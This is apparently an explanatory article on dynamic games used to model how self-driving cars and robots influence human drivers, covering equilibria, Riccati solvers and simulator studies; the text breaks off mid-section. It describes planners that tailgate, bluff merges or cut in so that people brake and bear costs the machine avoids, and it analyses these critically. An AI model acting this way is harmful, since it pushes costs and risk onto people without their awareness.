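# Tractable dynamic games as models of AI influence on human partners

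## Games over time and the meaning of influence

A dynamic game is a mathematical model in which two or more players act repeatedly on a shared situation, each trying to keep its own total cost low. Economists use such models for pricing, pollution and the extraction of natural resources. Over the past decade engineers have adopted them for machines that move among people, such as self-driving cars, and for devices that a person and a computer steer together. The usual alternative is software that predicts where the person will go, then plans a path around the prediction as if the person were a moving obstacle. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) points out that this can make a car far too timid and sometimes unsafe, because the prediction leaves out the person's reaction to the car. A game includes that reaction, so a computer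 can also choose an action in order to produce a particular reaction, which is roughly what engineers in this field mean by influence.

### A merge as a game

Take a self-driving car in the right lane of a highway that has to get into the left lane, where a person is driving slightly behind it. The *state* is the list of numbers that describes the scene at one moment: the position, speed and heading of both cars. An *action* is what a player does in one time step, here a steering angle and an acceleration. The next state follows from the present one and from both actions,

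$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t^M, a_t^H),$$

with M for the machine and H for the human, so neither of them controls the scene alone.

Each player has a *cost function*, which assigns a cost to each time step, and the player tries to keep the total small. The car's cost might include lost time, closeness to the other car and harsh braking. The driver's might include the same things with different weights. (Many robotics papers instead use a reward, which is a cost with the sign reversed.) The *horizon* is the number of time steps in the total, often covering only a few seconds of driving. A *policy* is a rule that gives a player's action for every situation the player can observe, such as "move over once the gap exceeds twenty metres". A *best response* is the action or policy that minimises a player's cost, given what the other player does.

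Now suppose each side makes a single decision. The numbers below are invented. Each pair lists the car's cost first and then the driver's.

| | Driver holds speed | Driver eases off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car stays in its lane | 3, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Car edges over the line | 10, 10 | 1, 2 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing only its own. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, defined it through mutual best response. One set of strategies "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first does as well as possible against the other players' strategies in the second, and an equilibrium is a set that counters itself. The table has two equilibria in which neither player randomises. In one, the car stays and the driver holds speed, at a cost of 3 to the car. In the other, the car edges over and the driver eases off, at a cost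 of 1 to the car. The definition does not determine which one occurs. Nash noted that, outside games of pure opposition, different equilibria can leave the players with different results.

Fixing who commits first removes this ambiguity. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, a leader commits first, foreseeing the follower's best response. The idea comes from von Stackelberg's 1934 work in economics, and control theorists extended it to dynamic games in the early 1970s, as Basar and Olsder (1980) recount. If the car leads, it edges over and the driver slows down. If the driver leads, by making clear that they will hold their speed whatever happens, the car stays in its lane. Each side would prefer to lead in this example, but leading isn't always an advantage. In the step-by-step version, the follower sees the leader's current action before responding at each step. Basar, Haurie and Ricci (1985)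 cite an example by Simaan and Cruz in which such a leader need not do better than in a Nash equilibrium.

### Open-loop plans and feedback policies

The table leaves out what the driver can see before acting, which matters a great deal. An *open-loop* plan fixes all of a player's actions at the start, from the initial state alone. A *feedback* policy chooses each action based on the state at the time. The survey *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) lists four equilibria as common in work on driving, which combine this distinction with the previous one: open-loop Nash, closed-loop Nash, open-loop Stackelberg and closed-loop Stackelberg.

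The car now moves first and the driver acts a second later. If the driver's action is an open-loop plan, both equilibria remain, including the one in which the driver is set on holding speed and the car stays where it is. If the driver looks before acting, the sensible policy is to ease off when the car has edged over (cost 2 instead of 10) and to hold speed when it hasn't. The car's best response to that policy is to edge over, so only one equilibrium is left. The costs are the same in both versions, but in the second the driver's action depends on the state, which the car can change.

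The choice between open-loop and feedback equilibria matters for influence because in an open-loop equilibrium each player treats the other's sequence of actions as fixed, so nothing it does early on can change what the other does later. Laine, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2021), in *The Computation of Approximate Generalized Feedback Nash Equilibria*, describe the open-loop approach as reducing the whole game to one static choice, which makes it easier to solve but removes the players' ability to anticipate reactions. In intermediate cases, one player sees the other but isn't seen, as when a driver hasn't checked the mirror. Janani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games*, give a method for solving some of these.

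Rowold, Langmann and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories for Competitive Racing with iLQGames*, solved the same racing game for both open-loop and feedback equilibria. A slower car (30 metres per second) started 50 metres ahead of a faster one (40 metres per second), which used the pipeline method and so assumed that the car in front would drive straight on at constant speed. They ran 260 simulated starts for each pairing of methods. When the chasing car's collision penalty was ten times the leading car's, the chasing car took an average of 9.3 seconds to pass a leading car that also used the pipeline method, 10.9 seconds to pass an open-loop one and 14.4 seconds to pass a feedback one. In the run they illustrate, the open-loop car gives way a little, while the feedback car blocks and forces the car behind to brake.

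Blocking led to more collisions, which occurred in 6.7 percent of the feedback runs, compared with 0.4 percent of the open-loop runs and 12.7 percent of the runs in which both cars used the pipeline. There were no collisions when both cars solved the game in the same way, but with equal collision costs, an open-loop car ahead of a feedback car was hit in about a tenth of the runs. An equilibrium helps players avoid collisions if they have all arrived at the same one. Two copies of a program will do so, but a program and a person may not, and these simulations included no people.

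As a compromise, many controllers in practice solve an open-loop game over a short horizon, carry out only the first action, then solve again from the new state. The resulting behavior responds to the state, but it is not in general the feedback equilibrium. *Approximate Feedback Nash Equilibria in Constrained Differential Games via Model Predictive Control* (Varga, Handwerker and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is because each new plan is still open-loop and treats the other player's future actions as fixed.

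### Why these games are hard to solve

The standard route to a feedback solution is dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s and which works backwards in time. Hungerländer (2008), in *Discrete-Time Dynamic Noncooperative Game Theory*, sets it out for games. With a single decision maker, the lowest cost still to come from state $s$ at step $t$ is

$$V_t(s) = \min_a \left[\, g(s,a) + V_{t+1}(f(s,a)) \,\right],$$

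the cost $g$ of the present step plus the lowest cost from wherever that step leads. One solves the last step for every possible state, then the one before it, and so on back to the start.

With two players, the solver must find an equilibrium in each state instead of a minimum. The car's best action depends on what the driver does in that state and on what both of them will do in every later one, and the driver's best action depends on the car in the same way. The solver therefore faces a series of nested equilibrium problems. For continuous states, Laine and colleagues show that the exact conditions contain derivatives of the other players' future policies, which in turn contain derivatives of policies further on, so the computation soon becomes unmanageable. An equilibrium also may not exist. Nash's existence proof covers games with finitely many strategies and allows players to randomise,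 so it does not cover a game in which players choose from a continuous range of steering angles without randomising. If some state has no equilibrium, the policies for the steps before it are undefined too, and if it has several, the solver must choose one.

Rowold and colleagues give an example of a game in which the players' reasoning can go in a circle. The car in front is on the left, so the driver behind considers passing on the right. But the leader will expect that and block the right, so the driver behind does better to stay left, which the leader will also expect. Their algorithm sometimes cycled in this way. They stopped it after a set number of iterations and found that it recovered within a few planning steps.

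The other obstacle is that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them, which Bellman called the *curse of dimensionality*. The model that Fisac and colleagues used describes two cars with about eight variables. If each variable can take twenty values, a table of states has 20⁸ entries, or 25.6 billion, and a ninth variable would multiply that by twenty. The computer must compare every pair of actions for every entry at every time step.

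They simplified the game by dropping variables. They kept the distance between the cars, their relative speed and the self-driving car's position across the road, and assumed that the human driver stayed in the left lane. That gave a grid of 101 × 17 × 43, about 74,000 states, over ten half-second steps. A second version let the human driver change lanes, which added a variable and increased the grid to about 227,000 states, even with coarser spacing.

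The two versions produced different driving in simulated overtaking. The car with the smaller model passed the person on the right. The car with the larger model first drove up close behind the person, because its model implied that a driver being followed closely would have reason to move over, and it passed only if that failed. The smaller game could not have produced tailgating as a means of pressure because it had no variable for the person's lane. A simplification made to save computation therefore also determined which kinds of influence the planner could find.

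A game is *tractable* if a computer can solve it, exactly or approximately, with a practical amount of computation. How much is practical depends on the application. Fisac and colleagues computed their tables in advance and had the car look values up. Varga and colleagues, whose work is aimed at shared steering and similar devices, re-solve their game every five milliseconds in simulation. Even in late 2026, they describe computing exact feedback equilibria of general games as rarely feasible beyond a handful of dimensions.

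Three simplifications do most of the work in this field:

- Restrict the form of the game. If the state changes linearly with the actions and the costs are quadratic, the backward recursion shrinks to a set of matrix equations.
- Fix who moves first. The circle of mutual anticipation becomes a one-way problem, in which the leader optimises over the follower's best response.
- Restrict who knows what. This one can help or hurt. If all players see only the initial state, the game gets easier. If each has private observations, it gets much harder: *Multi-Robot Coordination via Stochastic Dynamic Games with Strategic Decentralized Sparse Estimation* (2026) treats the closed-loop problem as fundamentally intractable unless one also limits the form of the policies.

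### What counts as influence

*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) gives the most explicit definition of influence. It starts with a baseline policy for the robot and another for the human. A new robot policy is influential if it has a higher expected total reward than the robot's baseline and the human responds to it with a policy different from their own baseline. In the paper's example, a person is speeding in the left lane, and the robot car's task is to keep that person at a safe speed. The car could stay in the right lane. If it instead merges in front of the person, and the person starts driving more defensively, the merge was influential.

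Some researchers measure influence as any departure from what the person would otherwise have done. Sagheb and colleagues added the reward condition because people's behaviour shifts around robots in many ways, not all of them meaningful. Their definition therefore excludes harmful side effects, such as a car scaring a driver into a swerve without gaining anything itself.

Taken literally, the two conditions don't require the robot's gain to come from the change in the person, though the paper's informal account makes clear that it should. The phrase "a different policy" is also ambiguous. A driver who has always braked for cars that cut in, and does so again, is following the same policy in a new state. It seems more useful to count any change in how the person acts, since otherwise the clearest cases of a car making someone yield would be excluded. To plan for such cases, the robot needs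 a *human model*, an assumption about how the person will respond to its actions. Most published methods use a static model, which assumes that the person's rule of response never changes with experience. The same researchers later tested this assumption with drivers.

A larger limitation is that this definition of influence considers the car's reward but not the driver's. If the baselines in the table above are the car staying and the driver holding speed, edging over cuts the car's cost from 3 to 1 and makes the driver ease off, so it counts as influence, even though it raises the driver's cost from 0 to 2. The same move would also count if the driver had been about to run into stopped traffic and it spared them a crash. A bluff would count too, in which the car begins a merge it does not intend to finish so that the driver drops back. The driver may not notice the influence in any of these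 cases.

Designers can include the person's interests in the machine's cost function, and they choose how much weight those interests get. Fisac and colleagues, for example, mention a penalty for forcing other vehicles into abrupt manoeuvres.

Work on the ethics of robots defines manipulation more narrowly. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) defines it as exploiting a person's cognitive or emotional processes to steer them in ways that mainly serve the system's or designer's objectives instead of the person's "reflective interests", and warns that this can happen without the person's awareness. Sagheb and colleagues use "manipulating" for any influence in their sense, including influence that slows a reckless driver down. A finding that a robot influenced people therefore doesn't establish that it manipulated them in the ethical sense. A game can provide part of the evidence, because it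 includes a cost function for the person, and one can check whether that cost rose (if the function is close to what the person really cares about). Deception and awareness also depend on what the person believes about the machine, and a game in which everyone sees the whole state and knows everyone's costs cannot represent false beliefs.

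## Linear-quadratic games and why they can be solved

A dynamic game is much easier to solve if the next state is a linear function of the current state and the actions, and each player's cost is quadratic, meaning it is built from squares and products of those quantities. Such a game is called a *linear-quadratic game*. Traffic isn't linear-quadratic, but many solvers for traffic work by solving a series of linear-quadratic games, so they rely on the same assumptions about people.

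### A cart pushed by a machine and a person

Suppose a cart stands at position 1, and a machine and a person would both like it to be at 0. Each gives it one push. If $u$ is the machine's push and $v$ the person's, the cart ends at

$$x = 1 + u + v.$$

The machine's cost is $x^2 + u^2$ and the person's is $x^2 + v^2$, so each dislikes the remaining distance and its own effort. For a given $v$, the machine's cost is lowest where the derivative with respect to $u$ is zero:

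$$2(1 + u + v) + 2u = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad u = -\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + v).$$

The person's best response is $v = -\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + u)$, by the same argument. Only $u = v = -1/3$ satisfies both equations, so it is the only Nash equilibrium. The cart ends at 1/3, and each player's cost is 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/9, or about 0.222.

Both would do better if each pushed by 2/5, which would leave the cart at 1/5 and give each player a cost of 0.2. But if the person pushes by 2/5, the machine's best response is to push by only 3/10. Each player alone bears the cost of its own push but shares the benefit, so both push too little.

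If the cart starts at another position $x_0$, each player pushes it by a third of $x_0$ towards zero and incurs a cost of $\tfrac{2}{9}x_0^2$. The policy is linear in the state and the cost is quadratic in it, which makes longer games solvable.

To see this, suppose each player pushes twice and the cart's position after each push counts towards the cost. The second push is the game just solved, starting from the position $x_1$ left by the first. Each player's cost from then on is therefore $\tfrac{2}{9}x_1^2$, in addition to $x_1^2$ for the position itself. So at the first push the machine minimises $\tfrac{11}{9}x_1^2 + u^2$, which is the one-step problem with a different weight. In equilibrium each player's first push is 11/31, or about 0.355.

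Influence already appears in this example. If each player had to fix both of its pushes at the start (the open-loop version), each would begin by pushing 4/11, or about 0.364. With feedback policies, each pushes slightly less at first because it knows that the other will later push by a third of whatever distance remains, so leaving the cart further out makes the other player push more. Because both do this, both end up worse off, with a cost of about 0.229 each instead of 0.223. The effect is tiny here, but it is the basic form of influence in a linear-quadratic game. The machine changes the physical state, and the person, following their policy, acts differently in response.

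### Solving the game backwards with matrices

With several state variables, $x$, $u$ and $v$ become lists of numbers and the motion is

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B_M u_t + B_H v_t.$$

The matrix $A$ describes how the state changes if nobody acts, and $B_M$ and $B_H$ describe the effects of the machine's and the human's actions. Over $T$ steps the machine's total cost is

$$J_M = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left( x_{t+1}^\top Q_M\, x_{t+1} + u_t^\top R_M\, u_t \right),$$

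where $Q_M$ sets how much each error in the state matters and $R_M$ sets the price of effort. The person's cost has the same form, with $Q_H$, $R_H$ and $v_t$.

Suppose the game is already solved from step $t+1$ onwards, and the machine's remaining cost, counting the state at $t+1$ itself, is $x^\top P^M x$ for some known matrix $P^M$. That is true at the end, where $P^M = Q_M$. At step $t$ the machine then minimises the price of its action plus this remaining cost, and the person does the same with $P^H$. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

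$$(R_M + B_M^\top P^M B_M)\,u + B_M^\top P^M B_H\, v = -B_M^\top P^M A\, x,$$
$$B_H^\top P^H B_M\, u + (R_H + B_H^\top P^H B_H)\,v = -B_H^\top P^H A\, x.$$

The right-hand sides are linear in $x$, so the solution is too: $u = -K^M x$ and $v = -K^H x$. The matrices $K^M$ and $K^H$ are the players' *gains*, which say how strongly each reacts to each part of the state. In the one-step cart game both gains are 1/3. Putting the two policies back into the motion gives $x_{t+1} = F x_t$ with $F = A - B_M K^M - B_H K^H$, and the machine's remaining cost one step earlier is

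$$P^M_t = Q_M + (K^M)^\top R_M K^M + F^\top P^M_{t+1} F.$$

This and the matching equation for the person are the *coupled Riccati equations*. They are coupled because each player's gain depends on the other's, and both gains enter $F$. The remaining cost is again quadratic, so the same calculation works at each earlier step. Hungerländer gives the full proof by induction, following Basar and Olsder's textbook. A computer works backwards through the steps to find the gains, then forwards to find the actions.

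One small matrix gives the remaining cost from every state, so there is no need for a grid of states, and the exponential growth described in the previous section doesn't arise.

The solution also covers targets other than zero, such as a preferred speed, by adding a constant term to each policy, $u = -Kx - \alpha$. Hungerländer points out that policies keep this form in the open-loop and leader-follower versions of the game. Gupta and Fridovich-Keil (2023), in *Game-theoretic Occlusion-Aware Motion Planning*, use this to combine the open-loop and feedback versions in one game. In their example, a car overtakes a truck that hides an oncoming car. They treat the stretches in which the drivers can't see each other as open-loop and the rest as feedback, and use the remaining cost of each stretch as the final cost of the one before it.

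### When there is exactly one solution

Two conditions are enough. First, $Q_M$ and $Q_H$ must never give a negative cost, and $R_M$ and $R_H$ must give a positive cost to any action other than doing nothing. Each player's cost at each step is then a bowl-shaped function of that player's own action, with a single lowest point. Second, the pair of equations for $u$ and $v$ above must have exactly one solution at every step, so that the players' best responses meet in exactly one place.

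In the cart example they always do, but in general there is no simple way to tell in advance. Salizzoni, Hall and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Bridging Finite and Infinite-Horizon Nash Equilibria in Linear Quadratic Games*, note that no known condition on the game's matrices guarantees it in general. *On finite-horizon approximation of an infinite-horizon feedback Nash equilibrium* (2025) proves a sufficient condition, which is roughly that the state would shrink to zero if nobody acted and that the players' actions affect it only weakly. This condition is quite restrictive, and the cart fails it because an unpushed cart stays where it is. In practice, a program can check the equations as it works backwards.

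Long horizons bring a different problem. With a single decision maker, the backward recursion settles on one policy as the horizon grows, whatever cost the designer attaches to the final state, but with two players it may not. Salizzoni and colleagues study a game with one state variable that grows fivefold at each step unless the players act, and in which effort costs the second player twice as much as the first. Without a final step, the game has three equilibria. Solving for the gains shows that the first player makes nearly all the correction in one, the second player does in another, and they share it about equally in the third.

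The recursion from a fixed end settles on one of the two lopsided equilibria, and the final costs determine which. The first player does nearly all the work if the final cost has weight 1 for both players, but the second player does if their weight is raised to 10. Nobody measures these weights, so it is worrying that a designer who picks them for convenience also determines which player the model predicts will do the work.

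In larger random games, the recursion sometimes cycled or never settled. In one game with three state variables and four players, it ended in a cycle of five policies. The full cycle stabilizes the state, but one of the five policies would destabilize it if the players kept using it. A controller that replans at every step and carries out only the first action may end up applying just that policy. In November 2026, *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control* (Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar, 2026) still described games of this kind without a final step as a largely open problem, except when the players' interests are directly opposed.

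### From linear-quadratic games to traffic

A car's path depends on the sine and cosine of its heading, and a cost for near-collisions isn't quadratic. Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games*, handle this by adapting a standard method for a single decision maker. Their algorithm starts from a guess at every player's policy and then goes through these steps:

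1. Simulate the game with the current policies to get a path for every player.
2. Approximate the game near those paths, replacing the motion with its linear approximation and each cost with its quadratic one.
3. Solve the resulting linear-quadratic game with the Riccati equations.
4. Move the current policies part of the way towards the solution.
5. Repeat until the paths stop changing.

The fourth step is there because the approximation holds only near the current paths. If the algorithm adopts the new policies in full, the players often end up so far away that the approximation is useless, and the next round makes things worse. The update is

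$$u_t = \hat{u}_t - K_t\,(x_t - \hat{x}_t) - \eta\, \alpha_t,$$

where $\hat{x}_t$ and $\hat{u}_t$ are the simulated state and action, and $\eta$ is a step size between 0 and 1. With $\eta = 0$ the path doesn't change, and with $\eta = 1$ the players adopt the full solution. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that a small fixed value such as 0.01 usually worked.

With one decision maker, the program can choose the step size by checking that the cost goes down. In a game, one player's cost may have to go up as another's goes down, so the program has no single cost to check, and the process is not guaranteed to converge.

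The time per iteration grows linearly with the number of time steps and in proportion to $N^3 n^3$, where $N$ is the number of players and $n$ is the number of state variables. Doubling the state variables makes each iteration take about eight times as long. Doubling the players usually doubles the state variables too, because each player brings its own position, heading and speed, so each iteration takes about 64 times as long. This is still far less computation than a grid would need. For a simulated intersection with two cars and a pedestrian, which has 14 state variables, a grid with twenty values per variable would have more than 10¹⁸ entries. The iterative method solved this game in under a quarter of a second on a 2017 laptop.

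It was also fast enough for a small wheeled robot crossing a room with two people in it. The robot planned ten seconds ahead and replanned every quarter of a second, and each solution took less than 50 milliseconds. When a participant made a sharp right turn that the solution hadn't predicted, the robot changed its path to keep clear. The demonstration included no comparison, so it shows that the method runs fast enough around people but not that it predicts their movements well.

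*An Iterative Quadratic Method for General-Sum Differential Games with Feedback Linearizable Dynamics* (Fridovich-Keil, Rubies-Royo and Tomlin, 2019) made the process more reliable by changing coordinates. For many vehicle models, the motion is exactly linear in suitably chosen variables, so only the costs need approximating. The algorithm can then take larger steps, and in the paper's traffic examples it converged more often and more quickly.

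The algorithm is fast, but it searches only near its current paths, so the starting guess can affect the result. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tested how much it did with three simulated people who had to change places in a narrow hallway. Of 500 random starts, 6 failed to converge. All but five of the rest ended in one of three patterns, which differed in who made room for whom. In those five, the players passed within half a metre of each other, although the costs penalised any distance under a metre.

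Even "local equilibrium" slightly overstates what the method finds. The final policies are an exact equilibrium of the last linear-quadratic approximation, but that approximation leaves out higher-order effects of one player's actions on another's costs. In the original game, a player might therefore still gain from a small change. (With one decision maker this problem doesn't arise, and the corresponding method does reach a local minimum.)

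Laine and colleagues give a related method that also handles hard constraints, such as a minimum distance between cars. They call its results "quasi-Nash" because it replaces the exact equilibrium conditions with an approximation that takes less computation. *Approximate Feedback Nash Equilibria with Sparse Inter-Agent Dependencies* (2024) uses the same kind of iteration to find policies that respond to only some of the other players, and likewise offers no proof of convergence outside linear-quadratic games.

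### Which equilibrium are people heading for?

If a game has several local equilibria, a robot that computes one may plan for an outcome the people around it don't expect. Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020), in *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, have the robot infer the equilibrium from how people move. In their simulation, two players crossing paths have two equilibria, one for each order of passing, and whoever goes first has a slightly lower cost. Three players have eight equilibria. In two of them, everyone circles the middle, clockwise or counterclockwise, and these have the lowest costs for all three players. The other six are the orders in which the three players can go one after another.

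The robot starts by solving the game from 50 random guesses. The solver always reaches the same result from the same guess, so each guess stands for an equilibrium. At every time step, the robot re-solves the game for each candidate equilibrium and compares everyone's predicted positions with their actual ones. It gives more weight to candidates that predict well and merges those that are the same equilibrium. It then plays its own part in the most likely one.

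Peters and colleagues compared a robot that inferred the equilibrium with one that picked an equilibrium at random and stuck to it. Over 100 simulations with three players, both the robot and the two simulated humans had lower costs when the robot inferred the equilibrium. In a separate test in which the robot only watched, inference made its predictions more accurate in the middle of the ten-second horizon, when the players have to sort out who goes first.

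Updating a solution took just under 2 milliseconds with three players. With five players and 150 guesses, planning each tenth-of-a-second step took 3.2 seconds on average. Updating the guesses in parallel would be faster, but the number of equilibria also grows quickly with the number of players.

The simulated humans in these tests were easier to interpret than real ones would be, because they had the cost functions that the robot assumed, agreed among themselves on an equilibrium and followed it. The robot also can't infer an equilibrium unless at least one of its starting guesses leads to it.

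*MultiNash-PF* (Bhatt, Askari and colleagues, 2024) searches for the equilibria more systematically. It assumes that each player cares only about its own path and effort, and that the players affect each other only through shared constraints such as not colliding. One can then write down a single function whose every local minimum is an equilibrium of the game, though the game may have other equilibria too. The method finds rough minima by sampling and then refines them, which took up to 50 percent less computing time than starting a solver from random guesses.

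They also tried it with a real person who had to swap places with a robot. The robot computed one solution for passing on the right and one for passing on the left. At first the person's path fitted both about equally well. Once it came closer to the solution for passing on the right, the robot chose that side too. In practice, local custom may determine which side people choose, but a robot that watches the person's path doesn't need to know the custom in advance.

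### What kind of person the model assumes

A linear-quadratic game represents the person as a matrix of gains, $v = -K^H x$. The gains may change between time steps, but only on a schedule fixed before the game starts. If two histories lead to the same positions and speeds at the same moment, the person reacts the same way. A car that has bluffed ten times gets the same response to its eleventh bluff as to its first. The person can't become wary, learn how the machine behaves or form a belief about what it is trying to do. Random jolts to the cart wouldn't change the gains either.

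The equations for $K^H$ also contain the machine's costs, so the model has the person react as if they knew those costs and had solved the game themselves. In the cart example, quadrupling the machine's effort cost would raise the person's predicted push from 1/3 to 4/9, even though the cart would still be at position 1 and nothing the person could see would have changed.

People and machines can instead reach the equilibrium by trial and error, but *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (2019) shows that players who keep adjusting their gains in the direction that lowers their own costs may never get there.

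The machine's policy can also depend heavily on the person reacting as predicted. Velasevic and colleagues give an example in which the state grows by 5 percent per step if nobody acts. At the Nash equilibrium, the two players' corrections add up to about 7 percent of the state per step, so the state shrinks by about 2 percent per step for most of the horizon. If the corrections fall short by more than about 2 percentage points, the state grows again. Even small departures from the predicted policies can therefore change the costs a great deal.

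The proposed remedy is for a player to plan against an imaginary opponent who may depart from the predicted policy but is penalized for doing so. When one player plans this way, the state shrinks by more than half at each step. Such planning makes the machine less dependent on its model of the person, but also makes it do more of the work itself.

The model is also limited because the person always reacts in proportion to the cart's position. If the cart is twice as far out, the person pushes twice as hard, and if it is equally far out on the other side, they push equally hard the other way. They never ignore a small deviation, and they never give up or panic at a large one. This may be a fair approximation for two people sharing a steering wheel and making small corrections, but it is much worse for a merge, in which a driver either lets the other car in or doesn't.

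Quadratic costs can't express the reason for that choice. A cost for being too close to another car is shaped like a hill, highest at zero distance and falling off on either side. The Riccati solution needs each player's problem to be shaped like a bowl with one lowest point, which rules out separate low points for passing on the left and passing on the right. The iterative methods handle this by approximating the hill near one path at a time, and Fridovich-Keil and colleagues mention adding a small constant to the cost matrices to help with the calculation.

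The choice between yielding and passing then becomes a choice between local solutions. Each solution fixes who yields, so within it the machine can only work out how to adjust to a driver who will yield, or to one who won't. In the merge game of the previous section, the most important kind of influence was edging over the line to make a driver yield who otherwise wouldn't. A planner that looks for one local solution never compares the two cases. The robot of Peters and colleagues considers both, but it leaves the choice to the people and follows them. It could probably speed up early to make them settle on letting it go first, but its planner has no step that would evaluate this.

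## Leader-follower games in autonomous driving

A leader-follower game lets the planner compare such cases. With the machine as leader, the planner predicts the person's best response to each possible action before choosing one, so every decision accounts for the machine's influence on the person.

### The cart with a leader

In the cart example, suppose the machine pushes first and the person sees the push before responding. The person's best response is still $v = -\tfrac{1}{2}(1+u)$, so the cart ends at $\tfrac{1}{2}(1+u)$ and the machine's cost is

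$$\tfrac{1}{4}(1+u)^2 + u^2.$$

The machine's cost is lowest at $u = -1/5$. The person then pushes by 2/5, and the cart ends at 2/5. Compared with the Nash equilibrium, the machine's cost falls from 0.222 to 0.20, while the person's rises from 0.222 to 0.32.

The machine gains by pushing less, because the person makes up half of whatever it leaves undone. Moving first shifts work onto the person without deceiving them. They see exactly what the machine has done and respond as well as they can. Their combined cost also rises, from 0.444 to 0.52.

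### Planning through the driver's response

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner for self-driving cars on this idea. They started from a game in which neither player knows the other's reward. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, a doctoral thesis that covers the work in more detail, gives two main reasons for not solving that game directly. No known method could handle it with continuous states and actions, and people don't seem to solve games in everyday tasks. The planner instead assumes that the driver takes the car's plan as fixed and makes the best of it:

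$$v^*(u) = \arg\min_v J_H(x_0, u, v), \qquad u^* = \arg\min_u J_M(x_0, u, v^*(u)).$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are sequences of actions over a short horizon, and $x_0$ is the current state. (Sadigh uses rewards instead of costs.) The car replans after each action.

The two problems are nested. There is no formula for $v^*(u)$, so the computer has to solve the driver's problem numerically for every plan it considers for the car. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, still names this nesting as a source of extra complexity in such planners. To avoid trying plans blindly, the planner of Sadigh and colleagues computes how the car's cost changes with its plan:

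$$\frac{dJ_M}{du} = \frac{\partial J_M}{\partial u} + \frac{\partial J_M}{\partial v}\,\frac{dv^*}{du}.$$

The first term is the direct effect of changing the plan, and the second is the effect that comes through the driver. The difficult part is $dv^*/du$, the change in the driver's best response. At a best response, the derivative of the driver's cost with respect to $v$ is zero, and it has to stay zero when $u$ changes a little. Differentiating that condition gives

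$$\frac{dv^*}{du} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 J_H}{\partial v^2}\right]^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 J_H}{\partial v\,\partial u}.$$

In the cart example the two second derivatives are 4 and 2, so $dv^*/du = -1/2$. The two equilibria differ only because of the effect through the person. At the Nash equilibrium this effect is $-1/3$ and the direct effect is zero, so the machine can lower its cost by pushing less.

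The method requires the driver's cost function to be smooth, and it searches only near the current plan. Like the iterative methods in the previous section, it can therefore miss a plan that would make the driver do something completely different.

The planner also needs the driver's cost function. Sadigh and colleagues learned it through *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for a reward that would explain how somebody behaves. They wrote the driver's reward as a weighted sum of five features: distance from the edges of the road, distance from the middle of the lane, speed relative to the limit, heading, and closeness to the other car. They then assumed that drivers are noisily rational, so that driving with a higher total reward $R_H$ is exponentially more likely:

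$$P(v \mid x_0, u, w) = \frac{\exp R_H(x_0, u, v)}{\int \exp R_H(x_0, u, \tilde v)\, d\tilde v}.$$

The learned weights $w$ are those that make the recorded driving most probable. The integral would normally be impossible to compute because it covers every way the person could have driven. The learning method approximates the reward near the recorded driving with a quadratic function, which gives the integral a known formula.

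The recordings came from a single driver, surrounded by automated cars on fixed routes. The planner used the resulting weights for every driver. In a later version, the car instead probes each driver's style. Because that style is hidden information, this version belongs to a different kind of game.

The strongest assumption is that the driver knows the car's plan. In Sadigh's derivation, the driver first extrapolates from the car's past actions. The thesis then replaces this estimate with the car's actual plan, on the grounds that a driver can tell what the car is about to do over a short enough horizon. That seems plausible for the next half second of a lane change, but much less so for a manoeuvre that takes several seconds. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (2023) studies leaders whose followers have to infer the leader's strategy from its past actions, in which case making the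 strategy easier to infer can be worth some loss elsewhere.

### Tests with drivers in a simulator

Sadigh reports a study of ten people, all with at least two years of driving experience. They drove a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals, viewing it from above. In the control runs, the automated car's reward covered only ordinary driving, such as keeping up its speed and avoiding collisions. In the other runs, the researchers added a term that rewarded the car for having a particular effect on the person.

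| Effect in the car's reward | What the car did | Difference from the control runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person drives slowly | Merged in front of them | Lower squared speed, F(1, 160) = 228.54 |
| The person moves left, or right | Occupied two lanes | Further to the rewarded side, F(2, 227) = 55.58 |
| The person crosses an intersection first | Backed up slightly | More people went first, χ²(1, 129) = 106.41 |

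All three results were significant at p < 0.0001. Nobody programmed the car to back up as a signal. The planner found this behavior because, in its model, going becomes more attractive to the driver when the car is further from the intersection.

Real drivers responded in the predicted direction but did not match the model exactly. For instance, their speeds differed from those of a simulated driver who followed the learned reward perfectly. The study is good evidence that a car can change how people drive if its reward favours doing so. It is weaker evidence for the driver model, because almost anyone slows down when a car cuts in front of them, and a much cruder model might have led to the same manoeuvre. An experiment with ten people in a simple simulator also can't show how long the influence lasts once drivers know the car. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*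 (2022) later tested this over 36 trials per person.

The car can influence drivers even when its reward has no special term for doing so. On a poster about the same work, Sadigh and colleagues compare two planners for a lane change. One treats the other driver as a moving obstacle and merges behind them, while the other predicts the driver's response and merges ahead, leaving them to brake. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, report that accounting for the driver's response is more efficient than planning around a moving obstacle. The efficiency gain is for the car, and at least part of it comes from the person behind braking.

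### Committing to a plan or deciding at every step

In the model, the car commits to a whole plan and the driver responds to all of it, but in practice the car carries out one action and then replans. To see why this matters, suppose the machine leads in the two-push version of the cart example from the previous section.

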